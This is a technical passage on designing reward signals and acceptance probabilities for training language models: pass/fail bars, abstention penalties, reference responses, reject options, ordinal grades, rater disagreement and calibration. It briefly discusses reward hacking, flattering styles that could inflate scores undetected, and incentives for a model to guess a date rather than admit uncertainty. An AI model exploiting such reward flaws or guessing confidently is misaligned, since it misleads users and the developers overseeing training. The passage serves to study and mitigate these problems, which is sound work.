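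On three search-based benchmarks, this method raised average accuracy by 6.7 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 9.6 points for one with 3 billion, compared with the best earlier reinforcement-learning method tested. The gain depended on accurate probabilities. After preparatory training on selected examples, the critic's estimates differed from observed success rates by about 0.04 on average. Without that training, they differed by 0.24, and the larger model scored about 9 points lower on one benchmark. A probability of passing can therefore record partial progress while the work is unfinished, but once the work is finished and known to have failed, the probability is 0 even for a near miss.

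In Ahmadi and colleagues' heart study, a pass/fail reward looks far worse than it does for code. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the training reward gave partial credit. The team then rescored the same 6,000 training answers as pass/fail. Only 21 of them (0.35%) passed, and an answer with 92% of the available credit scored 0. The answers came in 1,000 groups of six, so in at least 979 groups every answer would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing. The team did not train a model on the pass/fail reward, so its effect on a trained model is unknown.

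The main fault here seems to be the position of the bar. It demands near-perfection on a long list of criteria, which is much stricter than what a clinician calls acceptable. The clinician accepted 61% of the trained model's answers. If every answer had that chance of passing, about 95% of groups of six would contain both passes and failures, so a pass/fail reward could distinguish between answers in most groups. The clinician saw a later version of the model and different questions, but training had raised automated accuracy only from 36% to 50%, which can't explain a rise in acceptance from 0.35% to 61%.

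Partial credit alone did not guarantee a large gain in that study either. The team's two rewards raised accuracy from 36% to 50%, while two graded rewards from earlier work (a fixed weighted sum of the criteria and a single overall score) reached only 40% and 41%.

Levelling also hides differences between models in evaluation. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long computing tasks, such as repairing a data pipeline, and scored the completed parts of each. 6.4% of the runs reached the passing score of 0.95, and another 62.8% made partial progress that a pass/fail score would have recorded as failure. Ten models completed no task in full, but their average scores differed. This is a good reason to report graded scores for hard tasks, though the experiment did not test whether training on graded scores helps.

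Xie and colleagues saw levelling among passes when they scored research reports, even though their first scale allowed partial credit. A judge marked each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, for 0, 0.5 or 1. The total was approximately 1 in about half of all cases, so the score could not separate good reports from poor ones. The team suspected that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with. They then asked it to judge each report as a win, tie or loss against one by a stronger model. Early in training, the model being trained lost almost every time, and its scores collapsed to 0.

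Their final design had the judge score both reports in detail, then divided the candidate's score by the sum of the two. A candidate that at least matched the reference got 0.5 or more and earned the full reward. Lower cut-offs at 0.475, 0.45 and 0.425, which require about 90%, 82% and 74% of the reference's score, earned 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The reward therefore has four ordered bars, placed where the model's reports were likely to fall. The team describes the failed scales as preliminary attempts and did not compare fully trained models under each one.

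### The case for a third grade

Levelling can also hide changes in the scores behind a policy's verdicts. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models each verdict as an unreported score compared with a cut-off. Suppose the judge passes scores above 5, and training doubles every score's distance from 5, so that 4 becomes 3 and 7 becomes 9. No score crosses the cut-off, so every verdict stays the same, even though the failures are now worse and the passes better.

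The mathematics is short if the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. With a cut-off at c, the share that passes is

P(pass) = Φ( (μ − c) / s )

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Stretching the scores away from c multiplies both μ − c and s by the same factor, which cancels. With c = 5, a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 give a pass rate of 69%, and so do a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4. One pass rate can't determine two unknowns. Adding a second cut-off at 3, below which an answer fails outright, supplies the missing equation. The share of outright failures is 7% in the original case and 16% after the stretch, so the two cases are no longer indistinguishable. Cole proves that this holds for any number of criteria judged together, as long as the scores are jointly normal and the cut-offs stay fixed.

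To test the idea on real outputs, Cole trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science problems, and a larger model judged the outputs on seven criteria. Stretching the scores on any one criterion by a factor of 1.5 did not change the pass/fail results. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 outputs would detect the stretch at least 96.5% of the time, given full knowledge of both score distributions. An acceptance probability that depended on a score's distance from the cut-off would also reveal the stretch, because the probability would move towards 0 or 1.

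This evidence concerns what a developer can detect, and it doesn't show that training a model on three grades makes it better. Cole constructed the stretches, and searches through candidate outputs found no naturally occurring change that was exactly invisible. Using more grades also doesn't reveal a style that raises every criterion in the same proportions as real improvement, which flattery might do. In one constructed case, two policies had identical tables of grades although their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points.

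A more basic part of Cole's analysis failed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Cole models ordinary improvement as a change in one underlying ability that moves all the criteria together, but this model predicted the changes in grades worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical answers may improve on different criteria separately. The paper did not run the stretch test on HealthBench, so its evidence for a third grade comes from mathematics and science. A developer can still follow its advice to keep grades that a judge already produces, after checking that the judge uses the middle one. The inflated scores in *QUEST* also came from a three-level scale.

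### Guessing and the option to abstain

Suppose a customer asks when her refund will arrive and the assistant can't see the payment record. If a correct date earns 1 and a wrong date or an honest "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, more than the honest reply. If the reward is the probability that the reply is acceptable instead of a 0-or-1 verdict, the guess still earns 0.2 and "I don't know" still earns 0.

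A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one −k and an abstention 0, and let p be the probability that the answer is correct. The average score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for the penalty:

k = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75, 9 when t is 0.9 and 99 when t is 0.99. Another rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. It leads to the same decisions because it only multiplies the original scores by 1 − t and then adds t.

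The second version fits the acceptance probability well. If customers would accept "I can't see the record, but I have asked the billing team" 75% of the time, that reply has an acceptance probability of 0.75, and the assistant should give a date only if the date's acceptance probability is higher. The company can therefore find t by collecting labels on abstentions instead of picking a number in the abstract.

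High thresholds require accurate probabilities. At t = 0.9, an answer with a 95% chance of being correct earns 0.5 on average. If the true chance is 85%, the same answer loses 0.5 on average, so modest overconfidence makes answering worse than not answering.

Stating the threshold in the prompt does not reliably make a model follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state the scoring rule in the prompt, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, a higher threshold led to slightly fewer abstentions.

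They did little better when told how likely their answer was to be correct. On a measure where strict rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.04. Two of the 14-billion-parameter models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study did abstain more as the threshold rose. However, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

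Software can apply the threshold instead. Moon took each model's forced answer, asked the model whether the answer was true, used labelled questions to correct the resulting probability, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded t. This rule answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5, but the difference was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. When Moon derived the correction from one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, the rule scored worse at 0.75 than never answering. The performance of a fixed threshold outside the model therefore depends on how accurate the probabilities are for the questions it is applied to.

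Training may work better, though the evidence is mixed. Moon trained one model to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but it then answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although the rule requires the reverse. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. Moon also cites earlier work in which models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. A company with one fixed use, and so one value of t, may do better building the penalty into training than teaching a model to obey any number in its prompt.

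### One bar, several bars or a grade

One bar is enough when the response will be either accepted or rejected and users would take almost no extra risk of failure to get something better than a pass. This is true of proofs and most code changes. If nearly every response then fails, the developer should check that the bar matches the real decision before adding partial credit. If the bar is right and passes are still rare, partial credit should reflect the chance of eventually passing, which a convenient count such as the number of tests passed may not do.

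Several ordered bars suit work that people can handle in more than one way, for example by sending it, correcting it first or discarding it. The reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of clearing each bar, where each weight is the value that clearing that bar adds to clearing the one below. The clinician found 77% of the heart answers acceptable with at most minor issues and 61% acceptable as they stood. If an answer that needs minor corrections is worth 0.6 of one that needs none, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.61, or about 0.71. The 0.6 can come from the question about risk. It means that users would accept a 40% chance of failure to try for a clean answer instead of keeping the flawed one. Models that output a distribution over grades supply all the probabilities at once.

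As the number of bars grows, the weighted sum approaches a graded reward, which is the better choice for an essay or a report whose value keeps rising as it improves. To check a graded reward, the developer can show users pairs of responses with different grades and ask which they would rather have. If users often reject the response with the higher grade, as they did for many of the fabricated medical answers, the reward needs a separate bar for that failure.

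## Setting the bar and collecting labels that refer to it

Once the support company has decided to either send or withhold each answer, it needs labels that show which answers are good enough to send. Ordinary comparisons can't show this, because a rater's preference between two answers doesn't depend on where the company sets the bar. The company could instead have raters judge each answer by a written rule, compare it with a reference answer, or grade it on an ordered scale. It could also let raters reject every candidate.

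### A written standard with yes/no labels

The most direct method is to write the rule down, show a rater one prompt and one answer, and record g = 1 if the answer passes and g = 0 if it fails. The scorer outputs a raw score r, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −g · log σ(r) − (1 − g) · log(1 − σ(r)),  with p(x,y) = σ(r(x,y))

This loss is lowest on average when the scorer's probability matches the rate at which staff pass answers. Suppose staff pass 70% of a group of answers that the scorer can't distinguish. If it gives them all the probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. Giving them 0.9 instead would raise the loss from 0.61 to 0.76.

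*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) obtained labels of this kind from feedback people had already written on pairs of responses to 40,821 prompts. A language model turned each paragraph of feedback into principles, such as accuracy of information or readability of code, and recorded whether the response satisfied each one. The team then trained a reward model to answer Yes or No to whether a response to a prompt satisfies a given principle. The reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), a logit whose sigmoid is the probability of Yes when Yes and No are the only options.

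On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, this model was right 83.6% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data scored 78.5%, and a model trained only on the broad question of whether the response was helpful scored 79.9%. Naming the standard seems to help, although the best model was also given the principle that suited each part of the test. The test measures ranking, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

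A typical failure of this method is to train only on easy cases. The language model marked 13.8% of the principles "partially" satisfied, and the team dropped them because it couldn't tell how much "partially" meant. The team also kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised a similar one, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million. These filters make the labels cleaner, but a scorer trained without borderline answers has to extrapolate to them. A company deciding what to send needs the probability most for those answers, so it would do better to specify in the rule how to label them, for example by stating that an answer with the right amount but the wrong date fails.

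### A reference response

A company that already has a reward model trained on comparisons can avoid collecting new labels by choosing a reference response and using p = σ(r − r_ref). The choice of reference determines how high the bar is.

A canned refusal can serve as the reference for harmlessness but is too weak for helpfulness, so Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and used the 85th percentile of their raw scores as the helpfulness reference. To avoid sampling responses for every new prompt, they trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt alone. If the scores are roughly normal, the reference is the mean plus about 0.7 standard deviations for the 75th percentile, or 1.04 for the 85th.

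Another option is to compare the response with one or more random samples from the starting policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, average the result over M of them:

p(x,y) = (1/M) · Σ σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref,m) )

In their training runs, one reference worked about as well as ten, while applying the sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

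The table applies these references to the refund question. Answers A, B and C have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the starting policy gives them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. The canned refusal scores −1. The last row uses a better policy, which gives A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%.

| Reference | A | B | C | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canned refusal | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
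| Random answer from the starting policy | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Random answer from the better policy | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Answer C, which promises a free month that doesn't exist, beats the canned refusal 73% of the time. Answer A's score drops from 0.73 to 0.55 when the company upgrades the model that supplies the references, even though the answer is unchanged. A policy compared with its own random answers always averages exactly 0.5, however good or bad it is, because two answers drawn from the same policy are equally likely to win.

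The bar therefore depends on the model and on what that model can do on each prompt. If the starting policy gets a complicated billing dispute wrong every time, the 85th percentile of its scores belongs to a wrong answer, and a slightly better wrong answer will clear the bar. On an easy question, the same percentile may belong to an excellent answer, and good answers would then fail. Subtracting the reference score removes the prompt offset but doesn't fix this problem. A canned reply stays the same when the policy changes, but few standards other than harmlessness have a suitable one.

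*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the relative reading explicit by replacing a response's raw score with its quantile among the scores of 1 to 20 reference responses to the same prompt. With one reference, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, and with 20 it moves in steps of 0.05. This helps explain why performance rose steadily with the number of references in some of the paper's experiments. Fu and colleagues' sigmoid gives a graded value even with one reference.

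Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend using as the reference a good response that the policy can achieve and for which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. If the reference is too low, nearly every response soon scores close to 1 and the policy has little left to learn. Because it is harder for responses to be both helpful and harmless, they lowered the reference for that goal to the median in one experiment and the 75th percentile in another.

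Evidence from a related problem also favours a moderate reference. Some benchmarks rank language models by comparing them all with a single model, the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 anchors on 750 prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell the other models apart. The correlation with a ranking based on all possible pairs was 0.82 when o3 was the anchor and 0.96 when a mid-level model was. Similarly, if a reference nearly always wins or nearly always loses, most of the labels collected against it don't help distinguish between outputs.

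But the most informative reference may not mark the point where an answer becomes acceptable. A company can check by having staff apply its written rule to a sample of references for each kind of question. If 90% of the references on password questions pass but only 30% of those on billing disputes do, the same percentile is setting different standards for the two kinds of question.

### An option to reject every candidate

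Raters comparing two bad answers normally have to choose one. If they may also reject both, the same labelling session shows which answer is better and whether either is good enough. For its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, NVIDIA let raters mark both responses as invalid, but used that label only to discard examples. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) uses such rejections to locate the bar.

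Their model comes from the economics of consumer choice, where a shopper may buy one of several products or none. Response i has a value u(x,yᵢ) to the rater, and rejecting everything has a value c(x), which is the rater's threshold for that prompt. The rater adds independent random noise to each value and picks the largest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that gives simple formulas, then

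P(choose i) = exp(u(x,yᵢ)) / ( exp(c(x)) + Σⱼ exp(u(x,yⱼ)) )

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(c(x)), and writing R for u − c, gives

P(choose i) = exp(Rᵢ) / ( 1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ) ),  P(reject all) = 1 / ( 1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ) )

The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(Rᵢ), so Rᵢ is the log-odds of choosing response i over rejecting everything. R no longer includes an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Adding 7 to every R would still leave the preferences among responses unchanged, but the model would then predict almost no rejections, which would not match the raters' actual rejections. If a response is the only candidate, its chance of being chosen is its acceptance probability, σ(R), so R = 0 corresponds to p = 0.5.

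Suppose raters see answers A, B and C together and choose A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 5%, and reject all three 25% of the time. Then R is log(50/25) = 0.69 for A, −0.22 for B and −1.61 for C, which gives acceptance probabilities of 0.67, 0.44 and 0.17.

Independent noise is a strong assumption when the candidates resemble one another. If the company adds a near-copy of A to the set, the formula predicts that rejections will fall from 25% to 17%, because it treats the copy as another independent chance for raters to find something they like. But someone who rejects A will probably reject its copy too. A scorer trained on many sets of similar drafts would have to give those drafts lower scores to fit the rejections. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as an approximation and say that closely related candidates would need a richer model.

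### Why rebalancing the labels moves the bar

Developers often resample a lopsided dataset so that each outcome appears equally often. With a reject option, this corrupts the zero point. If Q is the true share of each outcome and H is its share after resampling, the fitted score becomes

R′ = R + log( H(i)/Q(i) ) − log( H(reject)/Q(reject) )

Suppose raters see two candidates at a time, reject both in 60% of cases and choose each one in 20%. Resampling so that each outcome makes up a third of the data adds log 3, or about 1.1, to every score. A response with a true R of −1 and an acceptance probability of 0.27 then appears to have an R of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52, which puts it above the bar.

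Every score rises by the same amount, so the ranking of responses doesn't change, and a benchmark that tests only ranking would miss the error. Balancing passes and failures among ordinary yes/no labels shifts those scores in the same way. Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing altogether, but a developer who recorded the original shares can use their formula to subtract the added constant. The original shares are worth keeping in any case, because a 60% rejection rate indicates that the policy needs improvement before its reward model does.

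### A test with simulated raters

Rho and Lee tested the reject option on film reviews. They trained a very small language model, with 270 million parameters, to write positive reviews, then had it write two continuations for each of 12,000 openings from negative reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied each continuation's true score, from −1 for fully negative to 1 for fully positive, with the bar at 0. To simulate a rater, they added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to the reject option's score of 0, then recorded the option with the highest result as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

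They first used the reward model for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. They counted a false acceptance whenever the winner's reward model score was above 0 but its true score was below 0. As N rose from 1 to 32, the winners' average true score improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210.

Both can happen because prompts differ in difficulty. On an easy prompt, extra samples are likely to include a good response that rightly scores highest. On a prompt where every response is bad, each extra sample is another chance for the reward model to overrate one. If it scores a bad response above the bar 5% of the time, the chance that at least one response passes is 5% with one sample, 19% with four and 81% with 32.

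The remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. Rho and Lee identified hard prompts by generating 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and keeping those where the reward model passed significantly fewer than 5%. They pooled the scores from these prompts and let F(τ) be the share of scores at or below τ. The threshold for N samples, τ_N, then solves

F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

The left side is the chance that all N scores are at or below the threshold, and the right side is the chance that a single score is at or below 0. The best of N responses to a hard prompt is therefore no more likely to pass than a single response was under the original threshold of 0. If 5% of the scores on hard prompts are above 0, only the top 0.16% may pass when N is 32. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four samples to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

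The most successful version of the system drew 16 responses and stopped if the best one scored above 0.60. Otherwise, it drew 16 more and required the best of all 32 to score above 0.75.

| | Best of 32, bar at 0 | Two rounds of 16, raised bar |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable responses let through | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable responses held back | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable responses held back | 177 | 336 |
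| Share of passed responses that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Share of acceptable responses passed | 95.4% | 65.7% |

Rho and Lee emphasise the 70% fall in false acceptances and the small drop in the average true score, from 0.486 to 0.466. The price appears in the third row. The raised bar prevented 147 false acceptances but held back 474 more acceptable responses, about three for each bad one stopped. That is a good exchange if a false promise to a customer does more than three times as much harm as passing a good draft to a member of staff unnecessarily. (The four counts in each column add up to 2,000, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the counts.)

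The simulation generated the raters' choices from the model, so the experiment shows only that the method works when raters behave exactly as the model assumes. It can't show whether real people reject answers this way or share a threshold. The simulated raters were also so noisy that even a continuation with a perfect true score of 1 would beat the reject option only 73% of the time. The raised thresholds require only a score with a meaningful zero, so they could also be used with a scorer trained on yes/no labels.

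### Ordered grades

Yes/no labels fix the bar when raters apply it. If the company later decides to send only excellent answers, it has to label everything again. Grades let it move the bar afterwards. The scorer outputs a probability for each grade, and the acceptance probability is the total at or above the bar b:

p(x,y) = Σ P(grade = k | x,y), summed over all k ≥ b

If the scorer gives answer B a 10% chance of a grade from 1 to 3, a 40% chance of 4 to 6 and a 50% chance of 7 to 9, B's acceptance probability is 0.5 with the bar at 7 and 0.9 with the bar at 4.

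The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model works this way. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes, it is a language model that reads a prompt and a response, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next word serve as the grade distribution. It learns mainly from comparisons, by maximising the probability that the chosen response's grade is higher than the rejected one's:

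P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ P(chosen has grade s) · P(rejected has a grade below s), summed over s

Comparisons alone don't give grades a fixed meaning, just as they don't give raw scores one. Raising every grade by one would leave the comparisons unchanged, as long as no grade went past the top of the scale. The researchers therefore labelled responses as bad, normal or good and trained the model to grade bad responses 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9.

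With the grades grouped into these three bands, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 26.7 percentage points for the untrained language model to 10.6 with comparisons alone and 5.2 with the band labels. Because the labels and the test both refer to bands, this result supports placing the bar at 4 or 7. The training does not define the difference between a 7 and an 8, so a company that moved the bar to 8 would need new labels.

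*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fits the probability of clearing each bar directly. It uses four grades, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trains the model to predict whether the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each prediction has its own cross-entropy loss, so each is an acceptance probability for one bar. The overall reward is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, which equals the expected grade.

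The grades came from users' follow-up messages in real conversations with chatbots, which makes them easy to collect but changes the event they refer to. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues recovered some positive cases from the neutral group and discarded the rest. The probabilities therefore describe users who react, who may be harder to please than the majority who don't.

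Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. The team found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the final 186,000 labels, and corrected them. When refusing was right, the smaller of its two models preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test pairs with the correction and 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, the model preferred the helpful response in 72.0% of pairs with the correction and 97.0% without it. The uncorrected labels reflected the user's satisfaction instead of the intended standard, and a few hundred of them were enough to move the bar for a whole class of requests.

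Graders also use scales differently. *RLBFF* rejected five-point scales because one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. If the bar falls between those grades, the two labels disagree about whether the output is acceptable. Written descriptions of the grades on either side of each likely bar would reduce the problem.

### Rater disagreement and an unsure scorer

Raters may disagree about the apologetic answer B because some customers like its warmth and others want a date. An acceptance probability of 0.6 can then mean that 60% of raters would accept it. If an answer says "We refunded you on Tuesday", the payment record shows whether that is true, so a probability of 0.6 reflects only the scorer's uncertainty about the record.

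Let θ be the share of raters who would accept the response. The scorer is unsure of θ, and p is its average belief about it. The variance of a single yes/no label then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[ θ(1 − θ) ] + Var(θ)

The first part is disagreement among raters, and the second is the scorer's uncertainty about θ. For answer B, θ is known to be 0.6, so the parts are 0.24 and 0. For the refund claim, θ is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so the parts are 0 and 0.24. A dataset with one label per response can't distinguish the two cases, because the labels have the same average and variance in both.

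Two labels on the same response can help distinguish answer B from the refund claim. Two randomly chosen raters agree about answer B 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). They always agree about the refund claim if both check the record and neither makes a mistake. Real raters do make mistakes, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates these from stable differences in how people interpret an item. Under that definition, asking the same rater again some weeks later helps tell the two apart, because a difference in interpretation should persist and a mistake usually won't.

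How to collect labels depends on why raters disagree. If the record settles the matter, the company should have someone look it up, or take a majority vote to cancel out mistakes, and train on the resolved answer. If raters differ in taste, a majority vote turns a 60% acceptance rate into 100% and trains the scorer to predict that everyone accepts answer B. The company should instead train on the share of raters who accept the answer. Adding raters makes the estimate of that share more precise, but doesn't push it towards 0 or 1.

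The reason an answer is doubtful also affects what to do with it. A member of staff who can see the payment record can resolve the doubt about the refund claim, but would only add one more opinion on answer B. For answer B, the company has to decide whose acceptance counts and write that into the standard, or give different customers different answers.

The risks also depend on why p is 0.6. Suppose the company sends the same message to 1,000 customers after a billing fault. If p is 0.6 because tastes vary, about 400 of them will dislike it. If p is 0.6 because nobody has checked whether the refunds went through, there is a 40% chance that the message is wrong for all 1,000. The expected number of bad outcomes is 400 in both cases, but only the second risks failing every customer at once, and checking the refunds first would remove that risk.

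A scorer's confidence poorly predicts how much raters disagree. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a commercial model that returns a probability for each yes/no question. The test used 142,658 online comments, deliberately including many contested ones, and the share of raters who called each comment toxic was known. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was −0.04. When the model gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters on average agreed. It was often most confident about sarcastic or coded remarks that divided raters.

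Yadav found a better signal of the raters' disagreement by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how uncertain its answers were. This uncertainty had a correlation of 0.60 with the disagreement. The narrower questions helped a general language model but not specialised toxicity classifiers, whose confidence already tracked the raters' disagreement. The model's original confidence, however, was better for choosing which automatic decisions a person should review to reduce serious errors. A company may therefore need one signal to find answers that require checking and another to find questions on which its standard is unclear.

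Training is one likely reason for the mismatch. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that developers optimise language models to predict the majority label, which does not train them to predict how large the majority was. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found that models' uncertainty only partly matches the variation among human labels.

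Training on the full spread of labels helps a model predict how raters disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, used 9,553 comments, each rated for severity by five people. A model trained on all five labels reproduced the shape of the raters' split on contested comments, while a conventional model put most of its probability on one grade even after recalibration. The model trained on all five labels also predicted the distribution of labels more accurately when both models were recalibrated the same way.

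The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model paper suggests reading disagreement from the grade distribution itself, with a wide spread indicating uncertainty and separate peaks indicating that annotators disagree. But separate peaks can also result from missing facts. The refund claim deserves a 9 if the payment went through and a 1 if it didn't, so a scorer that can't see the record should put a peak at each end, even though informed raters would all agree. To interpret the peaks, the company still needs some responses that several people have each labelled with the facts in front of them.

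## How accurate the probability must be, and how to calibrate it

Once it has labels, the support company can check whether 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are fit to send. How much an error in the score matters depends on how the company uses the score.

| Use of the score | What has to be right | Errors that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | The order | Anything that keeps the order |
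| Training on p | Differences between responses to the same prompt | Adding the same amount to every p for a prompt |
| Training on log p | Ratios between responses to the same prompt | Multiplying every p for a prompt by the same factor |
| Accepting responses above a threshold | The side of the threshold on which p lies | Errors that don't cross the threshold |
| Reporting a policy's acceptance rate | The average over that policy's responses | Errors that cancel out |
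| Multiplying several probabilities | The level of each one | Only errors that happen to cancel |

The two training rows hold because, with a KL penalty, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy. When the reward is log p, multiplying every p by the same factor adds such a constant.

Suppose answers A and B to one customer have true acceptance probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. A scorer that gives them 0.7 and 0.5 gets the difference right, so it is as good as a perfect scorer for training on p. But its ratio is 1.4 instead of 2, so training on log p would favour A too weakly. A scorer that gives them 0.8 and 0.4 gets the ratio right but doubles the difference, which has the same effect as halving β when training on p. With either scorer, A would pass a threshold of 0.6, although its true acceptance probability is only 0.4.

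A decision based on a threshold can tolerate small errors in the probability p. If sending a bad answer does three times as much harm as holding back a good one, sending is better when p is above 0.75. The harm from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true p and 0.75. Sending an answer scored 0.77 is a trivial mistake if the true p is 0.73 and a serious one if it is 0.40. Small errors can change the decision only when the true p is near the threshold, where a wrong decision does little harm. Farther from the threshold, only a large error can change the decision.

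Accuracy matters most when probabilities are multiplied, because errors in the same direction compound. If an answer must meet five independent requirements and has a 0.8 chance of meeting each, it has a 33% chance of meeting all five. If a scorer gives 0.9 for each requirement, the estimated chance of meeting all five is 59%.

### Right on average and wrong on every prompt

Suppose half of the customers' questions are about passwords, where 90% of the assistant's answers pass, and half are billing disputes, where 50% pass. A scorer that gives every answer 0.7 is calibrated on average, because 70% of the answers pass, but its score is 0.2 too low for password questions and 0.2 too high for disputes. If the company set the threshold at 0.75, it would hold back all the good password answers. At 0.65, it would send every billing answer, half of which are unfit to send.

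The same cancellation can go unnoticed in a scorer that looks more informative. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two weather forecasts that both put the chance of rain at 0.3 but differ on sun and snow. If it rains on 20% of the days with one forecast and 40% of the days with the other, the 0.3 is right on average but too high for the first forecast and too low for the second.

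The company could calibrate within groups, giving password answers 0.9 and disputes 0.5. But the pass rate may also vary among disputes, perhaps from 80% when the customer includes an invoice number to 20% when she doesn't. Calibration within each prompt is the strictest level. Among all the answers the assistant might give to one message, 80% of those scored 0.8 would have to pass.

Even that isn't enough for picking answers and training, because a scorer could achieve it by giving every answer the overall pass rate for its message. The scorer also has to tell good answers from bad ones for the same message.

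Where an answer key exists, software can check probabilities prompt by prompt. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, do this for mathematics. They take a partial solution, have a language model complete it many times, and count the share of completions that reach the correct answer. Reward models that score partial solutions often overestimate this share, which matters when the score determines how many solutions to sample. If each sample is correct with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one correct solution is

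N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of getting at least one correct sample, a system needs 7 samples when p, the probability that a sample is correct, is 0.5, and 21 when p is 0.2. If the scorer gives 0.5 but the true probability is 0.2, the system stops after 7 samples with only a 79% chance of having a correct one.

The support company would need people to grade each answer. Even twenty labels for a single message would leave a standard error of about 0.11, so the company can usually afford to check the probabilities only for groups of similar messages.

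### Measuring the error

To compare scorers, the company needs a measure that is lowest when the scorer gives the true probability. Suppose a share θ of some kind of answer passes and the scorer gives those answers q. Their average squared error, called the *Brier score*, is

θ(1 − q)² + (1 − θ)q² = (q − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest at q = θ. The cross-entropy used to train the scorer, which evaluators call log loss, has the same minimum. Its slope in q is

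(q − θ) / ( q(1 − q) )

which is negative below θ and positive above it. Statisticians call measures with this property *strictly proper*. Average absolute error lacks it. When θ is 0.7, absolute error is lowest at q = 1, so using it would favour an overconfident scorer.

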